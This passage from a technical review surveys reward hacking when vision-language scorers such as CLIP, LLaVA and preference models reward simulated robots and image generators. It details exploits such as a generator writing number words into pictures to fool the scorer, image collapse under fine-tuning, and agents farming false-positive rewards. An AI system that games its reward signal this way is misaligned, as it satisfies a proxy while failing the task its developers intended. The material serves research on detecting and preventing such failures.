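where ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and the label. Perfect agreement gives 0, and unrelated rewards give about 0.71. The distance fell steadily with model size. The success of the trained policies did not follow the same smooth curve: the three smaller models produced 0% and the largest 100%, in two training runs each. A developer watching the distance fall could not have told at which size training would start to work.

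The comparison has two limitations. The smallest model was OpenAI's original, which had a different design and training data from the other three, so the models differed in more than size. The labelled pictures also all came from policies trained against the largest model, so the distance, like accuracy on any fixed test set, may not reflect errors that another policy would expose.

### Dependence on how the scene looks

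Before the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues tried two standard control problems. In CartPole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The usual version ends the episode when the pole falls, so any positive reward would teach the agent to keep it up. They removed that rule so that the agent would have to rely on CLIP's reward, and it still learned the task.

In MountainCar, a car must reach the top of a hill. The goal sentence described a car at the peak, next to a yellow flag. With the standard, plain graphics, the CLIP reward was highest in roughly the right place but rose and fell erratically elsewhere, and training failed. The researchers then gave the car and the mountain realistic textures. With these textures and regularisation, the reward rose with the slope, and agents succeeded every time for most values of α.

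More realistic textures also helped the humanoid learn to kneel. The policy succeeded in 36% of episodes with the simulator's original textures and camera, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% with a fixed camera and better view as well.

These changes left the physics, the sentence and the correct pose as they were. The reward therefore depends both on what the robot is doing and on how closely the picture resembles the photographs in CLIP's training data. In these experiments, the dependence on resemblance hurt the agent, which could kneel correctly and still receive a poor signal. The agent could not change the scene's textures, so the texture results don't show an agent exploiting the effect. But robots can change other aspects of a picture, such as their distance from the camera or which parts of the body are visible, and any such change that raises the similarity is a potential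 shortcut.

Some environments are abstract by design and can't be rendered realistically. *ARM-FM* (2025) applied the same reward, including regularisation, to MiniGrid, a set of puzzles in which the agent is a red triangle that collects keys and opens doors. The agent made no progress on any task. *ARM-FM* attributes this to the abstract graphics and CLIP's weak spatial reasoning. The goal sentences may also have contributed, because they described past events, such as picking up both keys, that a single image may not show.

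### The case for larger models

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, reached more hopeful conclusions at Google DeepMind with a different reward. Instead of paying the similarity itself, they made the task description compete with descriptions of other tasks. For an image o and a goal l,

p = exp(cos(o, l)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(o, l′)/τ),

where the sum runs over the goal and the alternatives l′, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences count. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise. An episode ends as soon as the agent receives the reward.

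Suppose τ is 0.01, the goal has a cosine of 0.30, and two alternatives have 0.28 and 0.25. Then p is about 0.88. If brighter lighting raised all three cosines by the same amount, p would stay the same, so this method also cancels some irrelevant features. Its weakness is that p depends only on how the goal compares with the listed alternatives. A picture with cosines of 0.20, 0.17 and 0.15 gives a p of 0.95, although it matches the goal less well. With β at 0.9, the agent would be rewarded for the second picture but not the first. An agent could therefore earn the reward for a half-finished task that none of the alternatives describes.

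The agents worked in two environments. In Playhouse, a simulated home seen from the agent's viewpoint, they had to find objects, lift them or put them next to other objects. In AndroidEnv, they operated an emulated phone and had to open a named app. The agents' only reward came from CLIP, which stayed fixed. Baumli and colleagues also used data from the simulators to record true success on goals held out from training.

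True success rose along with the CLIP reward and did not fall while the reward kept rising, so Baumli and colleagues report no reward hacking "within the training budget". Success stayed below the reward throughout because CLIP sometimes rewarded the agent for goals it had not reached.

Here too, as the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they judged a fixed set of Playhouse recordings better, and agents trained against them succeeded more often. On the phone tasks, text describing the finished state, for example as a screenshot of the app on Android, worked better than an instruction to open the app, probably because web captions describe what a picture shows.

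By the end of 2023, there was a serious argument that better models would largely fix CLIP's faults as a reward. The known failures seemed to be failures of recognition, caused by poses that were too similar or graphics that were too unlike photographs. Recognition improves with model size, and two teams using different rewards, image encoders and tasks had found that this improvement carried over to the agents they trained, without changes to their methods. Rocamonde and colleagues expected future models to overcome most of the limitations they had met.

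Results from training, where one would expect reward hacking to appear, also gave the argument some support. Baumli and colleagues tracked true success while their agents maximised the proxy reward. The humanoid study evaluated the policies with the highest CLIP reward, which are the most likely to exploit CLIP's errors. In five tasks, the rater still saw the intended pose.

A sentence describing a task can leave out part of what the developer wants, and a larger model will not supply the missing part. Rocamonde and colleagues expected this risk to grow as tasks become more complex, and they called independent monitoring crucial.

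### What the two studies left untested

Neither study tested whether written words alone could earn the reward. This matters most for AndroidEnv, where app names appear on the screen and the agent can type. An agent told to open Gmail might raise the similarity by displaying the word "Gmail" without opening the app. The close match between reward and true success suggests this was uncommon, but a direct test would need screens that show the name without the app.

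The tasks also had goals that a single image can show. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later added the CLIP reward to the ordinary task reward of a simulated humanoid on tasks that involve movement. In the running task, the average return fell from 648 without CLIP to 15 with it, out of a possible 1,000. They explain that running requires alternating legs, while a reward for single images favours holding whichever pose looks most like running. Returns also fell for climbing stairs and for sliding, but rose for standing and for two balancing tasks.

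Both sitting tasks also got worse, so movement cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment does not refute the argument about size either, because Luo and colleagues used ViT-H-14, one of the models that had already failed at kneeling in the original study.

Manipulation raises a related difficulty because the reward needs to track the agent's progress toward the goal. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots the cosine reward over an expert's successful attempt and finds that it only partly follows progress. In *MARVL* (2026), rewards of this type often drop even as the robot approaches its goal, so an agent trained on them can lose reward for correct actions.

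The largest gap concerns long optimisation. A scaling curve shows how often a scorer is wrong on a given set of pictures, but a policy can exploit a single kind of error if it can reach and repeat it. Suppose a small model wrongly rewards one situation in 1,000 and a large model one in 10,000, which makes the large model ten times better on a test set. An agent that explored at random for 10 million steps, the length of the humanoid runs, would still come across about 1,000 situations that the large model wrongly rewards, and training would then make them more frequent.

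As with vivid colours in pictures, training favours an imitation of the task if it is easier to produce than success. Kneeling is fairly easy for the simulated humanoid, and a robot that looks as if it is kneeling usually is, so a policy has little to gain from an imitation. Standing with crossed arms is harder than ordinary standing, which looks almost the same. Most of the poses that the humanoid learned were like kneeling in this respect, so they provide little evidence about tasks that have a convincing imitation.

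The effect of longer training therefore remained unknown. Rocamonde and colleagues left robustness to optimisation pressure for future work, and Baumli and colleagues' finding applies only to the length of training they used. Stronger models did not remove the problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a VLM's yes-or-no verdicts collected more and more reward on an assembly task without ever completing it.

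## The first image generators trained against learned scorers (2023)

An image generator sets every pixel that the scorer receives, whereas a simulated robot can change a picture only by moving its body. In 2023, several groups fine-tuned text-to-image generators against learned scorers and soon ran into reward hacking. Leading examples of the two training methods were DDPO, which used policy gradients, and DRaFT, which used back-propagation.

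### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Kevin Black, Michael Janner and colleagues at Berkeley introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Policy gradient methods require the probability of the generator's output, which can't be computed exactly for a finished picture because many different noise paths lead to the same result. DDPO instead treats each of the 50 denoising steps as a separate decision whose probability can be computed.

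The generator draws each slightly cleaner picture x(t−1) from a normal distribution. The network predicts its mean μ from the noisy picture x(t), the prompt c and the step number t, and the variance σ(t)² is fixed, so the log-probability of a step is simple:

log p(x(t−1) | x(t), c) = −‖x(t−1) − μ‖² / (2σ(t)²) + constant.

The policy gradient then uses the sum of these log-probabilities over all 50 steps. Each step contains a random deviation from the predicted mean. The update moves the predicted means towards these deviations if the finished picture scores above average, and away from them if it scores below. Black and colleagues subtracted the running average for the same prompt from each score and divided the result by the spread, then made four updates for every 256 pictures.

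"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested four rewards. Two depended only on the size of the compressed image file. When small files were rewarded, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained, and when large files were rewarded, it added fine noise and sharp edges. The third reward was the LAION aesthetic scorer, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings. The scorer's highest-rated training images were mostly artworks, and the generator shifted from producing realistic animals to producing artistic drawings.

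### A reward made from a description

The fourth reward measured how well a picture matched its prompt, without any new human labels. LLaVA, a VLM that answers in words, received the picture and the question "what is happening in this image?". BERTScore, a measure of similarity between sentences, then compared the answer with the prompt. It gives every word an embedding that depends on the surrounding words. The version used here, called recall, looks for the closest match to each prompt word in the description and averages the results:

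score = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(pᵢ, dⱼ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the embeddings of the prompt's words and dⱼ those of the description's words. A description that leaves out part of the prompt loses points, while extra details cost little.

The training prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. After training, the pictures matched the prompts much better. The original generator never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had nothing to reinforce, but progress on easier prompts carried over to it. The pictures also improved for new prompts such as "a duck taking an exam".

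Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, which nobody had intended. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations. Pictures of animals doing human activities may usually be cartoons in the generator's original training data, or LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. In the second case, the cartoon style would be a shortcut that raises the score by making the picture easier for LLaVA to describe. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

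### Number words in place of the right number

In the clearest exploit, the generator was given prompts of the form "n animals" and learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Black and colleagues identified this as a typographic attack, to which CLIP was already known to be vulnerable. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder.

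For a prompt asking for six turtles, the reward works as follows:

1. The generator draws eight turtles and some letters that resemble "six".
2. LLaVA takes the letters as evidence of the number and describes the picture as showing six turtles.
3. BERTScore compares this description with the prompt, finds both the number and the animal, and returns a high score.
4. DDPO raises the probability of the denoising steps that produced the picture, including the ones that formed the letters.

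BERTScore receives only the two texts, so it cannot correct LLaVA's mistake. Training compares each picture's score with those of other pictures for the same prompt, so a picture needs only a slightly higher score to be reinforced. If LLaVA answers "eight" for most of the pictures, the few with lettering score higher, and training makes lettering more common.

Black and colleagues did not investigate why the generator learned to write the number instead of drawing that many animals, but writing was probably the easier change. The number of animals depends on the layout of the whole picture. To change eight turtles to six, the generator has to remove two and rearrange the rest, and a picture with seven is still wrong. Lettering occupies a small area and can improve gradually, since even a misspelled "sixx" can work. The word "six" is also the same for any animal.

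Drawing the right number of animals also raises the reward only when LLaVA counts them correctly. In a hypothetical example, LLaVA answers "six" for 50% of pictures with six turtles, 20% of pictures with another number, and 80% of pictures with the word "six" written in them. If a picture has the wrong number of turtles and no writing, drawing six would raise the chance of the answer "six" by 30 percentage points, and writing the word would raise it by 60. Training would therefore favour writing the word, even if the two changes were equally difficult.

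The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often the exploit occurred. But the lettering resembled the number in the prompt, and the reward included no requirement for text, so coincidence is unlikely. Covering the letters and asking LLaVA again would have tested the explanation directly. Garbled text appeared again in training runs in 2026.

Black and colleagues also trained a generator with ImageReward on four prompts and checked the results with the LAION scorer. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the LAION score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures. They considered the effect neither severe nor unreasonably fast. The drop shows that the pictures became less attractive, but not whether they had the right number of wolves, because the LAION scorer does not count them.

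Longer training eventually ruined the pictures under every reward, according to the *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* project page. To choose examples for the paper, the researchers looked for the last saved version of each generator before it began to deteriorate, so the good results depended on a person deciding when to stop as well as on DDPO.

### Training through the last denoising steps

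A month before DDPO, *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a preference scorer of the same name and ReFL, a method for training generators by back-propagation. The scorer's scores usually separated good pictures from bad ones after about 30 of 40 denoising steps, so ReFL stops at a random step among the last ten, predicts the clean picture in a single jump, and back-propagates the scorer's gradient through that jump. It also keeps training the generator on real pictures with captions, because the generator otherwise quickly overfits to the scorer. In human comparisons, the trained generator beat the original 59% of the time.

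DRaFT, short for direct reward fine-tuning, always finishes the picture before scoring it. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, first followed the gradient through all 50 steps and then through only the last K. With K = 1, only the final step matters:

x₀ = (x₁ − σ₁·ε) / α₁.

Here x₁ is the nearly finished picture, ε is the network's estimate of the remaining noise, and α₁ and σ₁ are fixed numbers. DRaFT treats x₁ as a constant, so the gradient for the network's weights θ is

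∂r/∂θ = −(σ₁/α₁) · (∂r/∂x₀) · (∂ε/∂θ).

The factor ∂r/∂x₀ is the scorer's gradient. To save memory, DRaFT freezes the original weights W₀ and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, for each adapted layer, which then uses W₀ + BA.

The gradient passes through only one step, but the whole picture can change because the same network carries out all 50 steps. When Clark and colleagues used the add-on only in the last few sampling steps, the pictures changed little. The add-on had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference.

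Back-propagating through more steps gave worse results, probably because gradients became extremely large over long chains. The original generator had an average HPSv2 score of 0.270. Training through all 50 steps raised it to 0.303, but training through only the last step raised it to 0.347. Xu and colleagues had found training on the last step alone very unstable, but it worked well for DRaFT, perhaps because DRaFT changed only the add-on. A variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished picture twice and repeats the last step each time, which gives a steadier gradient. It learned about twice as fast and reached 0.354.

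Clark and colleagues report that their method was more than 200 times as fast as DDPO with the LAION aesthetic scorer. They used corrected DDPO results because the original code for this reward had a bug. In the corrected run, DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4.

A simplified calculation shows why gradients help so much. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of d values in the picture, and a policy-gradient method estimates the best direction of change from N pictures with independent random variation in every value. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is then about

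1 / √(1 + (d + 1)/N).

For 10,000 values and 256 pictures, this gives 0.16, so most of each update is noise. Back-propagation finds the exact direction from one picture. The 0.16 figure does not apply to DDPO, because a real generator cannot vary each value independently. Back-propagation still has an advantage over DDPO for the same reason.

### Collapse and the looks of three scorers

DRaFT's test with the LAION scorer used the same 45 prompts as DDPO's, each naming a common animal. The pictures improved at first, but the generator eventually produced high-scoring pictures that were very similar to each other. The LAION scorer does not receive the prompt, so it cannot score a picture higher for showing a zebra when the prompt asks for one.

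Clark and colleagues take the collapse as a sign of deficiencies in the scorer and argue that fast training helps find them. However, the collapse doesn't clearly show that the scorer's ratings are wrong, since mode collapse can occur even with a faultless scorer.

The collapse can also be much more abrupt. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues backpropagated through the entire denoising process, and within two passes through the training data the model produced the same image for every prompt. They then backpropagated through a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, at each update. Human evaluators preferred this setting to the alternatives the researchers tried.

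Clark and colleagues compared scorers by training separate generators with the LAION scorer, HPSv2 and PickScore on the 45 animal prompts. They made one version for photographs and one for paintings, because the scorers behave differently on the two. The resulting pictures looked quite different, with HPSv2 generally leading to more colourful but less photorealistic ones. The scorers are the most likely source of the differences, since the starting generator, prompts and training method were the same. In longer runs on more varied prompts, training against HPSv2 or PickScore reduced both variety and photorealism.

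A generator trained on a mixture of all three scores also added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. But it followed some prompts better than the original generator did. It almost always succeeded with "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original succeeded less than half the time. HPSv2 and PickScore take the prompt into account, so the same training run can improve how well a generator follows prompts and also cause overfitting.

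Some of the gain depended on which scorer was used to measure it. Training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score only from 0.270 to 0.288, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. Even a gain on both scorers may not mean the images improved, since both scorers started from the same CLIP model and may share its errors. When Clark and colleagues used plain CLIP similarity as the reward, the score rose but image quality declined after many steps.

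### Attempts to prevent the collapse

In an appendix on reward hacking, Clark and colleagues describe several attempts to limit these effects. They first tried dropout, which randomly switches off units in a network, in the aesthetic scorer. The generator still collapsed with 95% of the units switched off, probably because the same features still raise the score on average, whichever units remain active in a given update.

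They then added a reward for differences between the pictures in a batch, measured either by the distance between pixel values or by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. Neither version was satisfactory. With a large weight on LPIPS, the pictures varied more, but they became overly stylised and their aesthetic scores fell. LPIPS is itself a proxy, and a generator can raise it with unusual styles as well as with different scenes.

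Another experiment addressed overfitting to a preference scorer. The researchers trained on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore, comparing three remedies:

- They stopped training early.
- They added a KL penalty.
- They scaled down the trained add-on, using W₀ + s·BA with s below 1.

Scaling worked best. It moves the generator part of the way back to its original weights. A developer can choose the scaling factor s after training, whereas each strength of the KL penalty requires a new run. Samples from the generator trained on all three scores used s = 0.75. Scaling does not repair the scorer, and it loses some of the intended change along with the unwanted change. Judging by PickScore also misses errors that PickScore shares with HPSv2.

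### Whether access to gradients makes hacking worse

DDPO and DRaFT both exploited their scorers, but researchers disagreed about whether back-propagation made the problem worse. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues suggested in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) that it does, because methods such as ReFL and DRaFT have direct access to the scorer's gradients. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 with ImageReward on 1.5 million prompts, using their own policy-gradient method and four others. Two of the four, reward-weighted training and RAFT, do not use the scorer's gradients. Reward-weighted training gives more weight to high-scoring pictures from the original generator, and RAFT repeatedly trains the generator on its own best-scoring pictures.

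| Method | Scorer's gradient | Loss on real pictures | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Policy gradient | No | Yes | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | No | Yes | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | No | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | No | Yes | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

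ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score, but people ranked it fourth, and its pictures were full of excessive detail and fine noise. This fits the hypothesis, but ReFL also raised the score much more than the policy-gradient method did, so its pictures might have been worse simply because training had gone further.

The comparison with DRaFT is more informative because DRaFT and the policy-gradient method had similar ImageReward scores. DRaFT's aesthetic score was lower, and people ranked it below the policy-gradient method. However, DRaFT was the only trained generator in the table without an additional loss on real pictures, and its runs used much smaller batches. When Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues removed the loss on real pictures from their own method, its pictures became grainy and less realistic.

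Reward hacking does not require gradients from the scorer, though they could still make it more likely. RAFT used no such gradients, yet it diverged during training and ranked last. Xu and colleagues had seen a similar decline, with RAFT's win rate against the original generator falling from 50% after one round to 21% after three. DDPO's number words also show that a generator can find a very specific weakness through trial and error.

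If the scorer is differentiable and both methods use the same random sampler, a basic policy gradient and full back-propagation estimate the same gradient on average. Access to the scorer's gradient affects how precisely each update moves towards the highest-scoring pictures, but not which pictures those are. Back-propagation may be especially good at finding faint patterns spread over many pixels, which random variation would rarely reveal. Truncation, clipping and different samplers also make the two methods differ.

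Other researchers look for the cause in how training distributes the reward over the denoising steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, agree that policy-gradient methods are less susceptible but need more samples. They suspect that scoring only the finished picture contributes to overfitting, so they train a second network to estimate a reward for each step. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) also blames the use of the same reward for all steps, which perform different functions. Policy-gradient training has not proved safe, however. Hong and colleagues found that image generators trained by reinforcement learning exploited a wide range of rewards, and *GARDO* (2025) lists extreme saturation and visual noise among the usual results of reward fine-tuning.

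A fair test would give both methods the same starting generator, sampler, prompts, scorer, trainable weights and additional losses. It would compare the pictures at equal scores, because the faster method has usually raised the score further after the same number of updates. A separate comparison at equal compute would show which method is more likely to overshoot in practice. The judges should be people, or at least a scorer that does not share a base model with the one used in training.

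The policy-gradient and DRaFT runs by Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues already have nearly equal scores. Repeating both with and without the loss on real pictures would show how much of the difference that loss explains.

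## Why false positive rewards mislead agents (2024)

The first agents to learn from CLIP similarity had short tasks, such as kneeling or opening an app. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tried similarity rewards on longer tasks that require following many instructions in order. Their agents did worse than agents that received a reward for exploring but no similarity reward.

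A reward model gives a false positive when it rewards behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, and a false negative when it fails to reward behaviour that does. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm because they lead the agent to pursue something other than the instructed task, while false negatives only leave it without guidance.

### Shared words and missing steps

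Huang and colleagues trace many false positives to two failures of the cosine reward. In the first, which they call state entanglement, shared words outweigh a difference in outcome. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share three of their four words, so their embeddings may be close together. An agent that takes the wrong pill can then collect much of the reward for the right one.

The other failure, composition insensitivity, affects instructions with several parts. For example, "Tidy the room before leaving" requires two actions in a fixed order, but a cosine reward may be high for an agent that leaves without tidying or tidies only after leaving. CLIP was already known to be weak with word order. In a long task, this weakness also creates extra work because the agent has to go back and do the step it missed.

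To test for these failures, the researchers took recordings with matching instructions and altered them in four ways:

- They played the frames in reverse.
- They negated the instruction, for instance by adding "do not".
- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order of one side only.
- They joined two pairs in the same way, then cut out one of the recordings or one of the instructions.

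The scorers still gave the altered pairs high similarity scores, even after fine-tuning on data that included similar altered pairs as examples of mismatches.

Some of these high scores are not clearly errors. If a recording shows two tasks in a row and the instruction mentions only the first, the agent has still followed the instruction. A scorer that receives only the latest frame also cannot detect a reversed recording. Negation is a clearer test, since even a single frame can show that the agent did what it was told not to do.

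### Training on three long tasks

The agents received a task reward only for reaching the final goal, and the scorer supplied rewards along the way. In principle, such rewards can help a lot, because without them training changes the policy more or less at random until the agent first succeeds. A random walk needs about D² steps to cover a distance D, so a distance of 10 takes about 100 steps in one stretch but only about 10 in total when split into ten separately rewarded stretches of length 1. This gain depends on the rewards being in the right places.

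Huang and colleagues used three environments:

- Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, with instructions that lead towards mining a diamond.
- Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game of ladders, traps and locked doors, for which the researchers wrote 97 instructions, such as "jump over the skull".
- The Minigrid task is a maze of nine rooms, in which the agent has to touch at least three objects in a given order.

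The scorer worked through the instructions one at a time. Once the rewards for an instruction added up to 2.0, it moved on to the next, whether or not the agent had completed the instruction. False positives could therefore also make the scorer move on too early.

Two scorers built on fine-tuned CLIP models supplied the rewards. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the current frame, and ELLM- compares it with the change over several frames. Other agents received an exploration reward from DEIR, a method that rewards unfamiliar observations and ignores the instructions. The final score combines the success rates s₁ to s_N on the N subtasks:

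score = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + sₖ)) − 1.

| Reward added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and exploration | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and exploration | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In Minigrid and Crafter, agents did worse with the learned scorers than with no extra reward. Adding the scorers to an exploration reward also removed much of its benefit. In Minigrid, adding Pixl2R lowered the score from 55.5 to 17.3. The differences in Montezuma's Revenge were too small to support strong conclusions.

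The Crafter results do not isolate the effect of false positives. The fixed list of instructions did not cover events such as a zombie attack, and Huang and colleagues found that the list hindered the agents. Even a scorer without errors might have lowered the agents' score by rewarding them for following the list.

On recorded examples from Crafter, about 98% of the matches the scorers accepted were correct. But those recordings came from expert players, and an agent in training produces a much wider range of behaviour.

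In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers mapped where agents collected rewards and found them spread over large parts of the room. Agents received some while falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, many rewards came before the agent had completed the instruction, and the scorers also missed many completed instructions. Both kinds of error probably contributed to the low scores there.

The agents in Montezuma's Revenge tended to repeat the easiest movements that earned a reward, such as moving in one direction, instead of harder ones that require good timing. One of the game's instructions is "walk left when the laser gate disappears". If a scorer rewards the walking regardless of the timing, an agent can earn the reward by walking left at any moment.

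### Simulated errors

Learned scorers make both kinds of error at once, and their training data may have other faults. To separate these effects, Huang and colleagues replaced the scorer with rewards computed from the agent's true position in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent's goal was to leave through a particular door. The exploration reward came from RND, another method that rewards unfamiliar observations.

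| Reward added to the task reward | Wins per training episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No wins | 0% |
| Exploration | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct subtask rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Exploration and correct subtask rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Exploration and small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Exploration and subtask rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The small rewards near each target simulate a scorer that accepts a near miss. An agent could collect one while falling off a cliff close to the right spot. Rewarding instructions completed in any order simulates composition insensitivity, and this was the most harmful. Agents kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", although they could not open the door without a key. Completing every subtask would still have earned the most total reward, but the agents rarely did so.

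Exploration alone, which is equivalent to adding a scorer that never gives a reward, produced three times as many wins per episode as exploration with near-miss rewards. This supports the claim that false positives are worse than false negatives.

Even when the subtask rewards were correct, agents that learned from them without an exploration reward won less often than agents that only explored. The instructions led agents down a ladder and over a conveyor belt, while the exploring agents discovered that they could jump straight to a rope.

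In another simulation, Huang and colleagues either removed a percentage of the correct subtask rewards or gave a one-time reward of 0.1 in the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did, although each was a tenth the size of a correct one. However, a game has many more irrelevant states than subtasks, so the same percentage adds many more false rewards than it removes correct ones. With 20 subtasks and 1,000 irrelevant states, an error rate of 10% would remove 2 points of correct reward but add 10 points of false reward.

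### How a small reward can outweigh success

An invented example shows why a weak false positive can matter so much. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives an agent 0.05 at every step for standing in a certain spot. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there for ever is worth

0.05 + 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.99² × 0.05 + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5.

Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, but only after 50 steps, so its discounted value is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The agent gets a higher return by staying where it is. Any false reward above about 0.006 per step would have the same effect.

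If the scorer instead gave no reward anywhere, standing still would be worth nothing and reaching the goal would still be worth 0.61. The agent might need a very long time to find the goal, but the best policy would be the same.

The limit of 2.0 per instruction reduces the problem. At 0.05 per step, the agent reaches the limit after 40 steps, for a discounted total of about 1.66. But the scorer then moves on to the next instruction, and if the same spot also scores well for that one, the agent has no incentive to leave.

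Some extra rewards can't cause this problem. Huang and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and others that adding a reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the best policy unchanged. Here Φ assigns a value to each state, γ is the discount factor, s is the current state and s′ is the next. With γ = 0.99, an agent standing still in a state where Φ = 1 would receive −0.01 per step. A cosine reward added at every step does not have this form.

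### The theoretical argument

Huang and colleagues treat the scorer's reward as an estimate h(s) of V*(s), the best return available from state s. When the only true reward is 1 at the goal, V*(s) is 0.99ᵀ for a state T steps away. Suppose an agent skips a necessary step and the scorer rewards it anyway. The estimate may be 0.90, as if the goal were 10 steps away, but the agent has to go back and needs 50 steps, so the true value is 0.61. False positives therefore make the estimate too high, while false negatives make it too low.

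The argument then adapts a result from heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, a 2021 framework by Cheng and colleagues. It splits the gap between the best possible return and the trained policy's return into two parts. One part, the regret, measures how far training falls short of the best policy for the modified reward. The other, the bias, comes from the modification itself. Leaving out discounting and constant factors, the bias is at most

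(sum of V* − h along the best path) + (sum of h − Ṽ* along the trained policy's path),

where Ṽ* is the best value under the modified reward. If the estimates are never too high, in a sense that the theory defines precisely, the second sum is zero or negative and only the first remains. If some are too high, the second sum can grow during training, because the policy learns to visit exactly the states with inflated estimates. Huang and colleagues find no general formula that limits this growth, and conclude that false positives make the bias unbounded.

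"Unbounded" overstates the result. The proof shows only that this method gives no useful limit on the bias from false positives. The harm itself can be limited. For example, in a task whose only true reward is 1, the gap cannot exceed 1. False negatives also matter, because every missed reward increases the first sum. The bound also allows for harmless false positives, such as a reward for moving towards a key before the agent has picked it up.

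The proof assumes that every instruction describes something any successful attempt must include, but this assumption fails in the researchers' own experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, the exploring agents reached the door without using the ladder or the conveyor belt, so those instructions were not necessary. An agent that skips them can be closer to the goal than the scorer estimates.

The argument also depends on the agent receiving a correct task reward even when the scorer gives none. If the scorer supplies the only reward, as it did for the kneeling humanoid, and never rewards success, the agent has nothing to learn from.

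### Fewer and rarer rewards with BiMI

BiMI, short for binary mutual information, is Huang and colleagues' remedy. It accepts more false negatives in order to reduce false positives.

The first step replaces the stream of small rewards with a single reward. The developer collects recordings that match their instructions, computes their similarity scores and chooses a threshold q that at least 90% of the scores should pass. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time its behaviour passes the threshold, and the scorer then moves on to the next instruction. In the invented example, the agent could no longer earn anything by staying in the same spot.

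The published procedure for choosing q is inconsistent. For 90% of correct pairs to pass, the threshold must be near the 10th percentile of their scores, but the pseudo-code uses the 90th percentile, which only about 10% would pass. In tests, the fine-tuned scorers recognised 95% to 98% of correct pairs, which fits the lower threshold. With either threshold, the calibration uses only correct pairs, so it does not guarantee a low false positive rate.

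The second step reduces rewards that occur too often. It starts from the mutual information between behaviour τ and instruction l, the average of log p(l | τ) − log p(l). This is high when the behaviour makes a particular instruction much more likely than usual. BiMI uses a simpler version without logarithms:

reward = max(1[score ≥ q] − p(l), 0).

The bracket equals 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. To find p(l), the developer counts how often each instruction passed the threshold under the previous version of the policy and divides by the total for all instructions. Suppose three instructions passed in 30%, 5% and 5% of steps. Their shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so the reward for passing the threshold is now 0.25 for the first instruction and 0.875 for each of the others.

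This correction depends on how often each instruction passes relative to the others. If all three instructions passed in 30% of steps, each would have a share of one third, the same as if they all passed in 1%. The correction therefore works best when a few instructions account for most of the false positives.

| Reward added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
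| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with the threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-. Most of the improvement comes from Minigrid, where Pixl2R's score tripled. In Crafter, the frequency correction worsened the results because it reduces the reward for repeated eating and drinking, which an agent needs to survive.

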